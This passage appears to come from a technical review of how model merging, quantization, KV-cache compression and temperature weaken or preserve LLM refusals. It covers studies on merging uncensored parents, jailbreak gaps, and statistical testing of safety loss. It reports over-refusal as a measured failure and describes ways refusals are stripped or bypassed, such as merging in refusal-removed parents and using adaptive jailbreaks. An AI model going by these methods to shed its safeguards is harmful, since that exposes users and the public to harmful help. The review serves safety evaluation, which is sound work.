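TIES is meant to keep the parent models' changes from cancelling each other out. It first drops the smallest changes in each task vector. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose safety training lowered a weight by 0.06, while mathematics and programming fine-tunes raised it by 0.04 and 0.03. The positive changes total 0.07, so TIES raises the weight by 0.035 and discards the change from safety training.

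DARE sets a random share of the weight changes from fine-tuning to zero and scales up the rest. If it drops 90% of them, it multiplies the others by ten, which keeps the expected change to each weight the same.

Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, moves along an arc between two parents instead of a straight line:

*θ(merged) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) × θ₁ + sin(λΩ) × θ₂] / sin Ω*

Here Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. When the angle is small, the sines are almost proportional to their angles and the formula reduces to a weighted average.

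### Where the data enters

None of these formulas uses text. Data affects a merge indirectly, through the parent models, because a task vector contains every change from fine-tuning, including unintended ones. If training on harmless instructions weakened a parent's refusals, its task vector includes that loss along with the new skill.

Data can also affect the merge directly, when someone uses a tuning set to choose the coefficients. A search program proposes coefficients, builds the merged model, scores it on the tuning set, and repeats with variations on the best candidates. The search may use one coefficient per parent or a separate one for every layer, or it may choose which layers to merge.

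The search uses the tuning data only to select among the models that the parents and the merge method can produce, so the data has less influence than it would in training. If none of these candidates refuses a certain kind of request, adding such requests to the tuning set will not produce one that does. But if some candidates refuse and others do not, the tuning set may determine which kind the developer keeps.

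A tuning set can also be labelled "safety" without testing whether a model refuses harmful requests. *EvoGM* (2026), which presents an evolutionary search method for merging language models, uses sixteen datasets, two of them for safety evaluation. The two are TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, and AbstainQA, which tests whether a model declines to answer when unsure. A search guided by such scores could favour a more truthful model that also complies with harmful requests.

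### An example with three coefficients

Suppose a developer adds a mathematics task vector to a safety-trained model and tries three coefficients. The scores below are invented. The refusal score is the percentage of harmful requests the model refuses.

| Coefficient | Mathematics | Refusals | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 95 | 77.5 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 88 | 77.0 |
| 0.7 | 69 | 60 | 64.5 |

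When the tuning set contains only mathematics problems, the best-scoring merge setting is 0.7. Compared with 0.5, it gains 3 points in mathematics but loses 28 points in refusals, and the developer never sees this loss because the tuning set doesn't measure refusals. When mathematics and refusals are weighted equally, 0.3 scores best, but only by half a point.

Now let w be the weight on mathematics and 1 − w the weight on refusals. The choice changes at two values of w:

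*0.5 beats 0.3 when 66w + 88(1 − w) > 60w + 95(1 − w), so w > 7/13 ≈ 0.54*

*0.7 beats 0.5 when 69w + 60(1 − w) > 66w + 88(1 − w), so w > 28/31 ≈ 0.90*

The mix of examples in a tuning set can determine this weight without anyone choosing it. If the set contains 90 mathematics problems and 10 harmful requests, and the score is the overall percentage of correct responses, w is 0.9. The expected scores are 68.2 for a coefficient of 0.5 and 68.1 for 0.7. A different reply to just one of the ten harmful requests could change the score by a full point and reverse the choice of coefficient.

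A minimum standard avoids this problem. If the developer rejects every candidate that refuses fewer than 85% of harmful requests, then picks the remaining candidate with the best mathematics score, they choose 0.5. The tuning set also needs harmless requests, to catch over-refusal.

### One unsafe parent

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning about choosing which models to merge. According to Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *When Skills Meet Safety*, it showed that merging skilled models into an aligned one without attention to safety makes the aligned model less safe. Hammoud and colleagues gave the models a fixed set of harmful prompts and used the classifier Llama Guard to judge the replies. As a remedy, they added synthetic safety data to the tuning set and optimised each merge again with that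 data.

The three-coefficient example shows why this can help. When the tuning set includes refusals, candidate merges that no longer refuse score worse. But the optimisation must be rerun for every merge, and it can find a safe combination only if the parent models can produce one.

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of an unsafe parent more systematically. They started with three safety-trained chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They added to each either a mathematics task vector or one from an "uncensored" model, a public version with the refusals removed. Using four merging methods and five coefficients from 0.2 to 1, they produced 120 merged models. They sent each one 400 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if two separate classifiers judged the reply harmful.

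On these fixed prompts, the attack success rate was 20% for the unmerged Qwen and 17% for the unmerged Llama. Merging in the uncensored parent raised these rates to as much as 61% and 54%, while merging in the mathematics parent never raised them. The unmerged Mistral started at 48%, and both parents raised its rate to between 51% and 65%. A harmless parent, such as the mathematics model, may therefore be safe to merge into one model but weaken the safety of another whose refusals are already weaker.

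The mathematics parent appeared to improve safety, lowering the rate to 9% for Qwen and 7% for Llama. Ma and colleagues attributed most of this drop to how the classifiers scored requests for copyrighted text. These results are evidence that merging can preserve refusals, but they don't show that a mathematics parent strengthens them.

The experiment also shows how a tuning set could miss the damage. With the uncensored parent at a coefficient of 0.6, Qwen's attack success rate rose from 20% to 46%, but its scores stayed at 80% on school mathematics problems and 74% on a general knowledge test. A search that scored candidates only on those two tests would not have penalized this parent.

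### Can a developer spot an unsafe parent from its weights?

Ma and colleagues also tested whether they could identify an unsafe parent from its task vector alone. They compared each chat model with a version with its refusal direction removed, and took the main directions of the difference in each layer as "safety directions". The share of a new task vector that lay along those directions was 99% for the uncensored parents and about 0.1% for the mathematics and programming parents.

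The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used the same kind of refusal removal to find the safety directions. Other unsafe parents went undetected. One had lost its refusals through further training and answered 63% of the harmful requests before merging, yet only 0.1% of its task vector lay along the safety directions. Adding it to Qwen raised the attack success rate from 20% to 47%. A parent trained on Alpaca's ordinary instructions had an overlap of 3.4% and raised the rate from 20% to 28%.

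When an unsafe parent does lie along these directions, a developer can remove that part before merging:

*θ(merged) = θ(start) + λ × (part of τ outside the safety directions)*

For the uncensored parent at 0.6, this reduced the attack success rate on fixed prompts from 46% to 18% in Qwen and from 31% to 18% in Llama, with little change in mathematics scores. For the parent that had lost its refusals through further training, it reduced the rate only from 47% to 45%.

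Ma and colleagues acknowledge that sending harmful requests to a parent model is a more sensitive test than examining its weights. This test is possible only when the publisher of a merge names the parents. The results for the Alpaca parent suggest that developers should also test parents trained on harmless data.

### The gap between fixed prompts and adaptive tests

A fixed-prompt test sends the same requests to every model. In an adaptive test, an attacker has a set amount of computation to search for wording that gets past a particular model's refusals. Ma and colleagues ran both kinds of test on a random subset of 50 harmful requests. The table shows attack success rates in percent at a merging coefficient of 0.6.

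| Model | Fixed prompts | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unmerged | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen with mathematics parent | 10 | 28 |
| Qwen with uncensored parent | 52 | 54 |
| Llama, unmerged | 20 | 22 |
| Llama with mathematics parent | 6 | 12 |
| Llama with uncensored parent | 30 | 34 |
| Mistral, unmerged | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral with mathematics parent | 64 | 54 |
| Mistral with uncensored parent | 58 | 68 |

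Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on fixed prompts, both before merging and after the mathematics parent was added. But under adaptive testing, Qwen's rates were more than twice Llama's. Anyone using only fixed prompts to choose between these merges would have missed most of the difference.

The researchers found more such cases when they tried published jailbreak wordings on three other models, each merged with a mathematics parent. Gemma-2-9B answered 2% of the plain requests and 60% of the reworded ones. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 14% to 70%, while Phi-4-mini stayed at 14%.

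Most of this weakness appears to have come from the chat models the merges started from, rather than from merging. The unmerged Gemma answered 64% of the reworded requests, slightly more than the merged version, and the unmerged Qwen2.5-7B was weaker under adaptive testing than its mathematics merge.

Ma and colleagues had decided in advance to report a general gap only if it averaged more than 15 points across models. The average fell short because the gap was large for some models and close to zero for others. They reported instead that a good score on fixed prompts does not predict resistance to attack. Fifty requests are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% interval for the unmerged Qwen runs from 35% to 61%), but Qwen and Llama ranked in the same order under three kinds of attack.

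Putting harmful requests in the tuning set therefore improves safety only on the kind of test those requests represent. Running an adaptive test on every candidate merge would take a lot of compute, so a developer might use fixed prompts during the search and run adaptive attacks on only the best few candidates.

### Mixing the data or merging the models

A developer with several goals can train one model on all the data, or train a separate model for each goal and merge the models. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using ten datasets of preferred and rejected replies.

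For merging, they sorted the datasets into five groups by what the labels measured, trained a separate copy of the same chat model on each group, and combined the five copies with a range of methods that need no further training. For mixing, they trained single models on the pooled data, using three methods to choose the proportions or filter out conflicting examples. They used both approaches with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

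The best merging method was RESM, which the paper introduced. It breaks each task vector into components, keeps a number of them that varies by layer, and gives more influence to parent models with unusually large changes. The average relative gain in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness with RESM was 15.0% for Llama and 3.4% for Mistral, compared with 10.2% and 1.5% with the best data mixture.

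The harmlessness score combines Salad-Bench, which measures how safe the replies are, and OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. Higher scores are better on both, but the two scores can move in opposite directions.

| Version | Llama: Salad-Bench | Llama: OR-Bench | Mistral: Salad-Bench | Mistral: OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 78.1 | 74.7 |
| Best data mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 |
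| Weighted average | 91.7 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 72.9 |
| RESM | 89.9 | 69.3 | 84.3 | 80.3 |

For Llama, the 35% rise in harmlessness with RESM came entirely from less over-refusal, and the model's replies to unsafe prompts became slightly less safe. For Mistral, RESM improved the scores for both over-refusal and unsafe prompts, which is better evidence that a merge can increase safety.

Whether merging models works better than mixing data depends on the merging method. Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is superior, but only four of the 13 merging methods they compared beat the best data mixture on Llama, and only four did on Mistral. The weighted average, the simplest method, did worse than the best mixture on both. Comparing the best of 13 methods with the best of three mixtures also favours merging, because a larger group is more likely to include one that does well by chance.

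Every merging method in the study combined the same five parents, so the study also helps to compare the methods. Across them, Salad-Bench scores varied by only about 4 points for each model, while OR-Bench scores varied by 42 points for Llama and 13 for Mistral. This helps explain why Ma and colleagues found so little difference between their four methods, which had attack success rates within 3.5 points of one another. They did not measure over-refusal, on which the methods in this study differed most. The two studies are not fully comparable, because each method used by Yang and colleagues also had its own settings for the size of the changes.

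### Using a merge to restore safety

Developers can also choose a parent because it is safe. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues started with models that each specialised in one of two technical fields. They interpolated between two task vectors, one from the specialist training and one from the training that had made a general chat model safe. According to the 2024 version of the paper, the merged models were about as safe as the chat model on two safety benchmarks and lost very little specialist knowledge.

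In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) merged only some of the layers. They fine-tuned chat models with low-rank adapters on mathematics or medical questions, which made the models answer harmful requests more often. They then trained a second adapter on harmful requests paired with safe replies, and used it to replace part of the first adapter in the layers that seemed to have become unsafe.

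To find those layers, they subtracted the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's weights, which gives a matrix V for each layer. They used V to project the fine-tuning change ΔW onto the directions of the original alignment training, and compared the result with the change itself:

*C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖*

*ρ = cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW*

If ρ fell below a threshold, they merged the layer:

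*new change = α × (fine-tuned change) + (1 − α) × (safe adapter's change)*

Suppose a layer has two outputs, V affects only the first, and fine-tuning changed the outputs by 3 and 4. The projection keeps only the first change, so ρ is 3/√(3² + 4²), or 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the method would merge this layer. If the changes had been 4 and 3, ρ would be 0.8 and the method would leave the layer as it was.

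The table shows results for three of the four models after fine-tuning on school mathematics. "Harmful" is the percentage of replies that a classifier judged unsafe on a set of harmful requests, and "maths" is the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Version | Llama 2: harmful | Llama 2: maths | Llama 3.1: harmful | Llama 3.1: maths | Qwen2.5: harmful | Qwen2.5: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
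| Original chat model | 5.0 | 22.7 | 11.3 | 73.8 | 14.2 | 54.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 27.8 | 27.4 | 28.3 | 78.2 | 22.1 | 77.0 |
| Fine-tuned with added safety data | 7.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| Merged with the chat model in every layer | 9.5 | 25.9 | 13.5 | 77.1 | 17.7 | 65.7 |
| SafeMERGE | 7.5 | 27.0 | 8.8 | 78.5 | 10.1 | 78.4 |

Every method that reintroduced safe weights or safe examples undid much of the harm. Merging with the original chat model needs no new safety data, but it lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 11 points. SafeMERGE kept the mathematics scores high and made two of these models safer than the originals. Adding safety data during fine-tuning worked nearly as well, so a developer who controls the training may not need to merge. Merging is more useful for someone who has only the finished model.

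For SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues trained safe adapters on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the one that gave the fewest harmful answers. They also compared thresholds and found that the best ones were between 0.6 and 0.8. For Qwen2, the plotted comparison used the same mathematics problems and harmful requests as the main results. Choosing settings on the test data tends to make results look slightly better than they would be on new requests.

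Training an adapter on safe replies to harmful requests could increase over-refusal, which the researchers did not measure. They also did not test jailbreak attacks, so the safer scores apply only to direct requests. Qwen2.5's low rate here may not hold under attack, given the gap Ma and colleagues found for that model.

The layer test also may not detect unsafe layers in particular, because the difference between a pretrained model and a chat model includes everything the chat model learned, such as how to follow instructions and format replies. SafeMERGE treats a change unrelated to that difference as a warning sign, whereas Ma and colleagues treated a change unrelated to their narrower safety directions as a good sign. The two rules use different reference directions, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a mathematics task vector might fail one and pass the other. The improvement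 in safety could come mainly from adding the safe adapter to many layers, whether or not those layers caused the problem.

### Is a merge at least as safe as its base model?

A special case of merging blends a chat model with the pretrained model it came from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did this in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* to make chat models less overconfident. "Calibration" in their title refers to how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, not to calibration sets.

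The merge coefficient ranged from 0, the pretrained model, to 1, the chat model. Some blends were less overconfident and also more accurate than either parent. For Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on a difficult knowledge test was 42.4% for the pretrained model, 39.8% for the chat model and 44.3% at a coefficient of 0.4.

Because blending could weaken safety training, the researchers ran two safety benchmarks across the range of blends for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Higher scores are safer on ToxiGen, which tests for toxic language, and lower scores are safer on WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge.

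| Coefficient | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (chat model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hu and colleagues argue that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". They assume this without showing it, and their results don't support it. All nine Qwen merges scored worse than the pretrained Qwen model on ToxiGen, and all nine Gemma merges scored worse than the pretrained Gemma model on WMDP, though the differences are at most 2.6 points and some may be noise.

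There is no mathematical reason to expect a blend's behaviour to fall between that of its parents, even though its weights do. Following instructions and refusing harmful ones are separate abilities, and a blend could keep the first while losing the second. Gemma's score for following instructions was 19.4% for the pretrained model, 47.5% at a coefficient of 0.5 and 76.2% at 0.9. A blend that follows instructions well but no longer refuses harmful ones would be more useful to someone seeking harmful help than a pretrained model that follows instructions badly. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures refusals, so the study can't show whether any of its blends followed instructions well but had stopped refusing harmful ones.

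Hu and colleagues also argue that a blend adds no new risk to the public because anyone can already download the pretrained model. This doesn't mean that the blend is safe, and this argument too fails if the blend is more capable of causing harm than the pretrained model. For a company that plans to replace its chat model with a blend, the chat model is the more relevant comparison.

In that comparison, even a small step away from the chat model, to a coefficient of 0.9, lowered ToxiGen scores by 28 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. Gemma's instruction-following score fell by less than one point, and its accuracy on the knowledge test rose by 1.6, so a developer who tuned the coefficient on accuracy would have seen an improvement. The researchers advise thorough safety testing before anyone uses such a blend.

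### How much each choice matters

The evidence is strongest for the choice of parents, because Ma and colleagues changed the parent while keeping the starting model, method and coefficient the same. For Qwen at a coefficient of 0.6, replacing the mathematics parent with the uncensored one raised the attack success rate on the 50 fixed prompts from 10% to 52%. The starting model also matters a great deal, since the rate with the same kind of mathematics parent was 6% for Llama and 64% for Mistral.

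The effect of the coefficient depends on the parents. With the uncensored parent, raising the coefficient from 0.2 to 1 increased Qwen's rate from 30% to 66%. With the mathematics parent, the rate stayed between 10% and 24%. Hu and colleagues also varied only the coefficient, keeping the same two parents, but they measured toxicity and hazardous knowledge instead of refusals.

The effect of the tuning set is harder to assess. Hammoud and colleagues' remedy changes the tuning set directly, but none of the other studies varies it while keeping the parents and method fixed. SafeMERGE varies the amount of safety data used to train a parent rather than the data used to tune the merge.

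A tuning set affects the model only by selecting a candidate, so its effect on safety can't exceed the difference between the safest and least safe candidates. For Qwen with the uncensored parent, results on the 50 requests differed by 36 points across the three coefficients tested, so a poor tuning set could do serious damage. With the mathematics parent, they differed by 14 points, and every candidate was at least as safe as the unmerged model on those prompts. Searches that set a coefficient for every layer have many more candidates to choose from, so the range could be wider.

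A developer should therefore test the refusals of the starting model and every parent before tuning anything. If all of them do well, a simple average with a fixed coefficient may need only a check of the final model. If one parent is weaker, the tuning set should include both harmful and harmless requests, and the merged model should meet a minimum standard on each. The final test should use different requests, because the search will have favoured whichever candidate happened to do well on the tuning set.

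## Testing the transformed model

Developers still have to compare a transformed model with the original, whatever data they used, because no one can yet predict from the data or the settings how the transformation will affect its refusals.

### The procedure

1. **Send the same prompts to the original and the transformed model.** Use the same chat template and the same limit on reply length for both.
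2. **Measure refusals of harmful and of harmless requests, and report the two rates separately.** Include harmless requests that sound alarming.
3. **Add adversarial, multilingual and multi-turn prompts.** The pruned Llama 2 from Chhabra and Khalili's study and the quantized Qwen that Al Hakim and colleagues tested both became less safe in ways that plain requests in English didn't reveal. A multi-turn test spreads the harmful request over a conversation, for example by building trust first.
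4. **Test the exact file that users will run, with the same software and decoding settings.** Kaya compared two 4-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B that both took up 5.00 bits per weight once their scales were counted. When the reply began with a compliant opening, one copy gave harmful answers 4.1 points more often than the original. The other, made with llama.cpp, showed no significant change.
5. **Keep the test prompts out of the auxiliary data.** This includes close variants from the same collection. The developer has to set these prompts aside before the transformation begins.

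Someone also has to label the replies, preferably without knowing which model wrote them. In Kaya's study, a judge model agreed with human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model tested. Many of the disagreements were over replies that the 128-token limit cut off just as the model began to comply, so a longer limit should make labels more reliable.

### A paired test

Suppose a developer sends 200 harmful requests to both models and gets these results:

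| | Transformed model refuses | Transformed model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Original refuses** | 166 | 14 |
| **Original answers** | 4 | 16 |

The refusal rate falls from 90% to 85%, a net loss of 5 points. To judge whether chance could explain this, the exact McNemar test looks only at the 18 requests on which the models differ. If the transformation had no tendency in either direction, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability that 4 or fewer of the 18 go from answered to refused is

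*(1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ = 4,048 / 262,144 ≈ 0.015*

Doubling this probability, to allow for an equally large change in the other direction, gives a p-value of about 0.03, so a loss this uneven would be fairly unusual if the transformation had no overall effect. The 95% margin of error on the 5-point loss is about 4 points.

A test that ignored the pairing and compared 180 refusals with 170 would give a p-value of about 0.13. Pairing helps because some requests are much easier to refuse than others, and sending both models the same requests removes that source of variation.

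The same net loss is weaker evidence when more replies change. If 24 requests went from refused to answered and 14 went the other way, the loss would still be 5 points, but the p-value would be about 0.14. That wouldn't show that the model was safe either, since a loss of 10 points would still be plausible. Kaya therefore calls two models equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies within 5 points of zero. With as much disagreement as in the first example, reducing the 95% margin of error to 2 points would take roughly 850 requests.

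Even a nearly perfect copy can be expected to change some labels. Kaya found that running the same weights twice, always choosing the most likely token, produced identical text. An 8-bit copy had almost the same likelihood scores as the original, but the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of requests, depending on the model. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall rate moved by no more than 1.2 points. An 8-bit copy is a useful comparison for a 4-bit one because it shows how many labels change when little else does.

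Testing several languages, attacks and kinds of request also raises the chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one is about 40%. The Holm correction, which Kaya used, compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.005, the next with 0.0056, and so on. The 0.03 in the example would fail that standard. The simplest approach is to name one main test in advance and treat surprises in the others as reasons to collect more data.

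### Why averages can hide a loss of refusals

A refusal rate is already an average over requests, so gains on some can conceal losses on others. Combined scores can hide more, as Qwen's did after recovery training. In von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, seven compression methods covering pruning, quantization and distillation went through tests on more than 40 datasets. The safety score averages three ratios, each comparing the compressed model with the original:

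*safety score = (100 / 3) × (ratio for resisting jailbreaks + ratio for refusing misuse + ratio for answering harmless requests)*

Suppose the original resists 80% of jailbreaks, refuses 90% of plain harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless requests that sound alarming. A compressed copy scores 64%, 72% and 84%. The ratios of the copy's scores to the original's are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.4. This gives a safety score of 100, which should mean that the copy has kept all of its safety, even though it refuses plain harmful requests 18 percentage points less often.

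This is a weakness of the combined score and doesn't undermine the study's main finding, that a compressed model can keep its performance without keeping its safety, fairness or privacy. Measured performance also depends heavily on which quality test a developer picks. A 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.8% of the original's score on knowledge questions but 87.4% on reasoning. A copy pruned with Wanda to 50% sparsity kept 83.7% on knowledge and 40.2% on reasoning.

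Averaging over models causes a similar problem. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), from the research programme behind the audit described below, compared quality and refusals across quantized versions of each model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the two fell together, with a correlation of 0.94. In Microsoft's phi-2 the correlation was −0.69, so versions with better quality scores tended to refuse less. Pooled across all models, the correlation was close to zero. Each model had at most eight versions, so the exact size of these correlations means little, but the pooled figure would mislead anyone working with either model.

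### The 2026 audit of quality as a stand-in for safety

Kadadekar's June 2026 audit, introduced earlier, most directly tests whether a developer can skip safety testing when quality holds up. It covers 51 combinations of six models with up to seven GGUF precisions and with AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits. Kadadekar flagged a version as a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10.

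Nine versions met this rule, with refusals down by 12 to 68 points. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. The other four AWQ and GPTQ versions, all made from Qwen models, also refused less often, but their quality fell too, so a quality check could have caught them.

#### Keywords and judges

The refusal figures come from a keyword search. Banterhearts also reports the change according to a judge model, Gemma 3 12B, for seven of the nine versions. All figures are changes in percentage points.

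| Version | Quality | Refusals, by keyword | Refusals, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 | −44.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 | −37.4 |
| phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 | −28.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 | −21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 3-bit GGUF | +1.0 | −13.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit GGUF | +2.4 | −12.3 | −3.6 |

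By the judge's labels, the five AWQ and GPTQ versions would have met the 10-point rule, though three of the losses are much smaller, and the two GGUF versions would not have. After GPTQ, phi-2 refused only 3.2% of harmful requests according to the keyword search but 41.9% according to the judge, so some of the apparent collapse was a change in how the model worded its refusals.

Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them, and none of the flagged versions changed category. This is reassuring, but both judges could make the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels.

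#### Size and software

The refusal figures for each version come from 220 prompts. According to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), the tests could reliably detect only refusal losses of 18.3 points or more, and four of the nine hidden dangers involve smaller losses. But this threshold appears to be based on an unpaired comparison. Every version of a model received the same prompts, so a paired test could probably confirm some of the smaller losses.

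A more serious problem is that the software changed along with the format. The original models and the GGUF versions ran in Ollama, a program for running models locally, while the AWQ and GPTQ versions ran in Transformers, a Python library. If the programs formatted prompts differently, for example, this could have affected both refusals and quality. Such a difference might help explain why the quality score of Llama-3.2-1B rose by more than 8 points with both AWQ and GPTQ, which is a strange result for rounding to produce.

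Banterhearts suggests that quality rose because the model was writing fluent harmful answers instead of short refusals. This can't be the full explanation, because the quality scores came from separate prompts for tasks such as summarizing and writing code. Running the unquantized model in Transformers as well would have separated the effect of the software from that of the format.

#### The screening index

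Kadadekar also proposes a cheap way to decide which versions need a full safety test. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) measures how far a model's refusals have drifted from their usual form. It combines changes in four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the model's most common opening
- the share that have an opening no other refusal uses
- the overall variety of openings (their entropy)
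- the average length of a refusal

Each change is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the index is a weighted sum:

*RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄*

Here φ is the rescaled change in a feature, and w is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and 0.40 or more as high risk. Of the 45 compressed versions, 23 scored below 0.10. These 23 included none of the nine hidden dangers, nor a tenth version that nearly met the rule. The second feature alone would have caught nine of the ten.

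The perfect score is limited evidence of the index's accuracy because Kadadekar set the weights and cut-offs on the same 45 versions used to test it. Recomputing the weights with each version left out in turn gave the same result, but the features and cut-offs were still chosen using the full set. Even without this problem, detecting ten out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 72%. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index for other models and software.

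The index may also be partly circular. If a model starts to word its refusals differently, its RTSI score will rise, and a keyword search that misses the new wording will count fewer refusals. The index saves little work, because computing it requires sending harmful requests to both models and collecting their refusals. A developer who has done that has finished most of a refusal test and might as well label the replies.

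#### Was the calibration data to blame?

The audit can't show how the choice of calibration text affects safety. Kadadekar names no calibration dataset, and Banterhearts used the tools' default calibration data, group size and bit-width. Each AWQ or GPTQ copy of a model therefore reflects a single choice of calibration text, which was never varied.

Banterhearts nevertheless calls the absence of safety prompts from calibration data "the structural gap that enables safety collapse". A comparison with Q4_K_M, a GGUF format, seems to support this. Banterhearts describes the format's scales as based on the weights alone, and none of the six versions in it was a hidden danger. But Q4_K_M also uses a different rounding method, about 4.85 bits per weight instead of 4, and different software, any of which could account for the result.

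Other tests of the same formats conflict with the audit's results. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that 4-bit AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. Kaya's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy complied 5.2 points less often. In the audit, both formats lowered this model's refusal rate by more than 20 points, but Kaya used different conversion software, smaller groups of weights and different prompts than the audit did. The audit is therefore weak evidence that AWQ and GPTQ are unsafe in general.

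### Settings that matter after the file is finished

#### The attention cache

As a model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token at every layer. This attention cache, or KV cache, takes up much of the memory in long conversations. Software can store it in fewer bits without changing the model file, so a safety test run with an uncompressed cache may not show how the model behaves for users.

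Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on a total of 1,894 prompts. They left the weights at 16 bits and compressed only the cache. Their main measure is the share of the original refusals that turn into answers:

*conditional flip rate = requests that go from refused to answered / requests the original refused*

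In the worked example above, this is 14/180, or 7.8%. The measure excludes the four requests that changed in the opposite direction, so it should appear alongside the net change.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3%, but its perplexity had already risen sharply at 6 bits, so an ordinary perplexity check would have caught the problem. Unlike Mistral, Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7% of its refusals at 3 bits, even though its perplexity rose to 31.0. No single number of bits was safe for every model, since Qwen began to fail at 6 bits and Gemma-2-9B only at 2.

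The problem also appeared in vLLM, which many companies use to serve models. Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one of vLLM's 8-bit floating-point cache formats and 7.1% with another, compared with 0.2% with a simulated cache that used evenly spaced 8-bit values. An 8-bit setting is therefore not always safe, even though Kaya's 8-bit weights were.

A badly damaged cache can make a model refuse more safe prompts and also answer more unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, and it answered 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. A developer who looked only at the total number of refusals could have concluded that the model had become more cautious.

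In multi-turn conversations with a 4-bit cache, Qwen lost 75% of its refusals and Mistral lost none. The researchers say such conversations amplify the pattern, but both figures are lower than the single-turn ones. The prompts differed, so the comparison doesn't show that multi-turn conversations are safer either.

The researchers trace the failures to the way a cache shares its number scale. Suppose one channel, or position in the list, has values spanning a range of 100, while another that helps with refusals spans only 5. With 4 bits and a shared scale, the steps are 100/15, or about 6.7, so nearly all the variation in the second channel disappears. With a scale of its own, its steps would be 0.33. To see whether separate scales would help, the researchers compare flip rates at the most sensitive layer:

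*per-channel reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales / flip rate with a shared scale)*

A high value suggests using finer scales, and a low one suggests keeping the most sensitive layers at 16 bits. The full procedure takes about 35 minutes on a graphics card and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals. Because the procedure uses harmful prompts to choose a setting, the final test needs different prompts.

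#### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks others. Most of the experiments above used a temperature of 0, but many deployed assistants use a higher one.

Prasad and Pal tested nine models at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision and at six temperatures from 0 to 1, collecting about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations. Quantizing to 4 bits generally had a mild effect. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the least safe of the nine, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Averaging the results over all nine models would have made this increase look small.

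Temperature mattered more for consistency. For vulnerable models, the measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even when the average attack success rate had changed only modestly. The combined effect of temperature and quantization was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects, so they did not systematically make each other worse. But the 8-bit copies used GPTQ and the 4-bit copies used AWQ, so the study can't separate the effect of bit width from that of the quantization method.

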